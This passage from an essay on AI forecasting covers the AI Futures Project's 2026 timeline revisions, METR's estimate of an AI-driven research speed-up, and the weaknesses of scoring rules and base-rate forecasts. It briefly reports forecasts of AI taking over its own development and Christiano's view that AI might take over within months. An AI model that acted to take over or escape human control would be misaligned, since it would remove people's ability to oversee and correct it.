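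Todd included himself among the people who had expected progress to be slower than it was. In March 2025 he wrote down what the trend implied for the end of 2026, and progress exceeded those figures. Extending the trend therefore predicted recent AI progress better than expecting little change did, but it was still too conservative in at least this case. When growth speeds up, a forecaster who extends the earlier rate will underestimate it, as someone extending the growth of bridge spans from 1820 would have.

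### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project forecasts mostly from trends and mechanisms, and its dates have moved both earlier and later. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and take over its own development. *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, published in The Independent in January 2026, reported that the group had just moved its dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and put his forecast at around 2030. The group's new date for superintelligence was 2034.

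Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast earlier instead. His median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update also estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the speed in the original scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident in them.

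Then METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

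They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

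The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it looks, because they share much of their evidence, a good deal of it from one company. Another of the methods was a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can produce runaway AI progress. Davidson also made the most careful base-rate forecast, in 2021, so he is responsible for both that and one of the most aggressive mechanism-based forecasts. The two are consistent, because the 2021 work deliberately left out this kind of evidence and the newer model assumes runaway progress.

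Other forecasters also changed their predictions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that Christiano now expected very rapid progress soon and thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Zvi agreed with the direction of these changes but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought that many were responding to evidence they should have used months earlier.

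A revised forecast shows what its author now believes, not what has happened, and the AI Futures Project believed something quite different in January. Several forecasters have moved together, but they are reacting to the same report, so their agreement doesn't amount to several confirmations. If that report overstated the speed-up at Anthropic, they will all be wrong.

The revisions show that the AI Futures Project's August model did not predict the speed-up. The group looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. That is a reason to doubt the August model and some reason to be cautious about the November dates, because one of the methods used to produce them filters runs of the same model.

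### How little the record can settle

Forecasts of no change can score well for a long time even when they are wrong. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2 per cent yearly chance of some large catastrophe. A forecaster who says 2 per cent every year will usually have a worse record than one who says zero, until the catastrophe happens.

Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who correctly puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent may score only slightly better than one who puts it at zero. The penalty for each forecast is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the forecaster who says 2 per cent gets 49 penalties of 0.0004 and one of 0.9604, for a total of 0.98. The one who says zero gets a single penalty of 1. Until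 the catastrophe happens, the forecaster who says 2 per cent has the worse score. Over a 20-year record, there is a 67 per cent chance that no catastrophe occurs and the forecaster who says zero scores better.

Forecasters who practised on short-run political questions may have learned to expect little change for this reason. Sempere adds that questions about the distant future give them few chances to find out whether the habit still works. The choice of forecasters matters too. In January 2023 his own group, Samotsvety, whose members also have good records, gave a 31 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The definitions differ, and Samotsvety had seen ChatGPT, but the gap is still too wide to treat either number as the view of skilled forecasters in general.

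Sempere worries most that nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. A forecaster who updates on evidence shifts probability among the hypotheses they have considered. If none of those describes the true course of AI, more evidence may only make them more confident in the wrong hypothesis that fits it best. His example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky, which had thought about advanced AI for many years without foreseeing the rise of language models.

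The tournament's four AI questions provide too little evidence to outweigh these difficulties. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the AI experts gave the Olympiad outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent, so the result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. The ratios for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But they all depended heavily on how fast language models improved after 2022, and if progress had stalled, the superforecasters would probably have done better on all four. If the questions overlapped completely, they would count as one, with a ratio between 2 and 4.

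Even 65 to 1 would compare two groups of forecasters, not two methods. Nobody assigned forecasters to use either base rates or trends, and people in both groups mixed the two. A forecaster could also have done well with base rates by choosing a narrower reference class, such as earlier AI benchmarks, and looking at how quickly systems had mastered them.

The scores are also no guide to whose forecasts of runaway AI to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, including the risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero.
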